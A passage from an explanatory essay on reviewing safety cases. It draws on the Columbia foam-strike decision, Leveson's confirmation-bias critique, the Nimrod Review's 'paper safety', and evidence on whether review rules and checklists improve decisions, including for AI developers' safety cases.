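| Confidence | The tiles will probably hold. No finding on the RCC | Must stay with the finding |
| Dissent | The team still wants pictures | Unanswered |
| Residual risk | Accepted by: | Blank |

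The third entry would have blocked the finding of no danger if NASA had also required that reviewers call a hazard "shown safe" only when the model was within its validated range or other evidence supported its result outside that range. The engineers might have replied that Crater exaggerates damage and ignores the tile's dense layer, and a lenient reviewer might have accepted this for the tiles. The fourth entry would still have blocked the finding for the whole wing, because nobody had tested foam against RCC.

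The record would have to start on the day somebody notices the hazard. By 23 January it was probably too late for a rescue, but the third entry could have been written on 18 January, because it needed only the test limit and the size estimate that Boeing's analysts made that day. In NASA's later rescue plan, managers would have requested pictures by the same date.

If the finding had been blocked, the managers could have ordered pictures or signed the last line. Ham might have signed, since she believed that nobody could repair the damage or rescue the crew. But she would have had to state that belief in writing as her reason for accepting an unknown risk to seven people, and a reader might have asked whether it was true.

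### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read unclear evidence in its favour. She would prefer engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. The Columbia engineers' slide about "conservatism" illustrates the bias she describes.

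Assurance 2.0 already includes a search for defeaters and counter-cases, and the DeepMind reviewers explicitly adopted Leveson's approach. These measures answer her objection only if someone other than the author has the time and standing to attack the case. A developer who lists a few defeaters and declares them unimportant has followed the steps of the method without correcting the bias.

The Nimrod Review described a worse failure, in the safety case for a Royal Air Force aircraft. In September 2006 the aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He found that they had treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the most important dangers. Reviewers could treat a record the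 same way and still fill in all eight entries.

Feakins and colleagues, who call this failure "paper safety", think many AI safety cases may repeat it because developers write them after building the model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that testing is only one step. They want AI developers to start the safety case early and maintain it until they retire the system. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk. That is true of good practice, but even an industry with decades of experience can fall short of it, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case.

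Careful checking also cannot make up for reviewing the wrong hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. They blame the requirements themselves, and cite the 737 MAX as an especially bad example. If they are right, reviewers should spend more time on the list of hazards than on the calculations.

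### What the rules cost

One round of the DeepMind review took about four person-months, and AI developers under commercial pressure will want something quicker. The rules will also delay some sound decisions. Suppose an organisation dismisses 1,000 hazards, ten of them wrongly. If the rules stop eight of those ten and delay 10 per cent of the 990 sound dismissals, reviewers will have 107 cases on hold, of which only eight, or 7.5 per cent, were wrongly dismissed.

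The rules cause about 12 needless delays for every wrong dismissal they catch. They are worth having if the harm avoided in one real case is more than 12 times the harm done by one needless delay. That is easily true when the delay means taking a picture and the harm avoided is the loss of a crew, but it may not be when the delay means missing a launch window and the harm avoided is a minor repair. If only one dismissal in 1,000 is wrong, the ratio rises to about 125 needless delays for every wrong dismissal caught.

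People who see mostly false alarms may also begin to sign without reading. The Board warned that extra layers of protection make an organisation more complex and can cause failures of their own. A sensible compromise is to record the decision and the validated range for every hazard, and to complete the rest of the record only if the model is used outside that range or a failure could kill. The DeepMind reviewers would likewise match the effort to how severe the harm is, how exposed people and systems are to it, and whether anyone could control it once it began.

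### Is there evidence that such rules improve decisions?

The Board cites figures from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. The corporation reported that 2.9 per cent of the launches it was involved in failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial launches. But the figures come from a briefing at one of the corporation's own forums, and the two groups of launches may have differed in their rockets and budgets as well as their reviews.

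The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk of an accident at about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year. The Navy encourages dissent, but it also trains its crews constantly and keeps the program's director in office for at least eight years, so nobody can tell from this record how much that encouragement contributed.

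A rule can achieve little if it exists only on paper, as NASA's history shows. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created an office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. Government auditors found in 1990 that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation, and reviews in 1999 and 2002 again found that its safety staff were not independent enough.

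The evidence from AI consists mostly of the impressions of people who tried the methods. The two DeepMind reviewers who formally weighed the test results found that the exercise forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend it only if time permits. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also thought that trying to quantify confidence improved a safety case, even when the numbers were not credible. Neither team compared its work with that of reviewers who had skipped these steps.

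Controlled experiments support at least one of the rules. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked students to assess studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. Telling the students to be fair did not stop them from favouring studies that agreed with them. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction reduced this bias. A reviewer could have asked the Columbia engineers whether they would still have dismissed Crater for being used outside the range of its tests if it had predicted shallow dents.

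Surgeons have tested a checklist on a much larger scale. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in eight hospitals that introduced one. Five years later David Urbach and colleagues examined 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had begun to require public reports on the use of checklists. Deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could have been chance. The eight hospitals had volunteered and trained their staff, while many of those in Ontario may have marked the checks as done without doing them.
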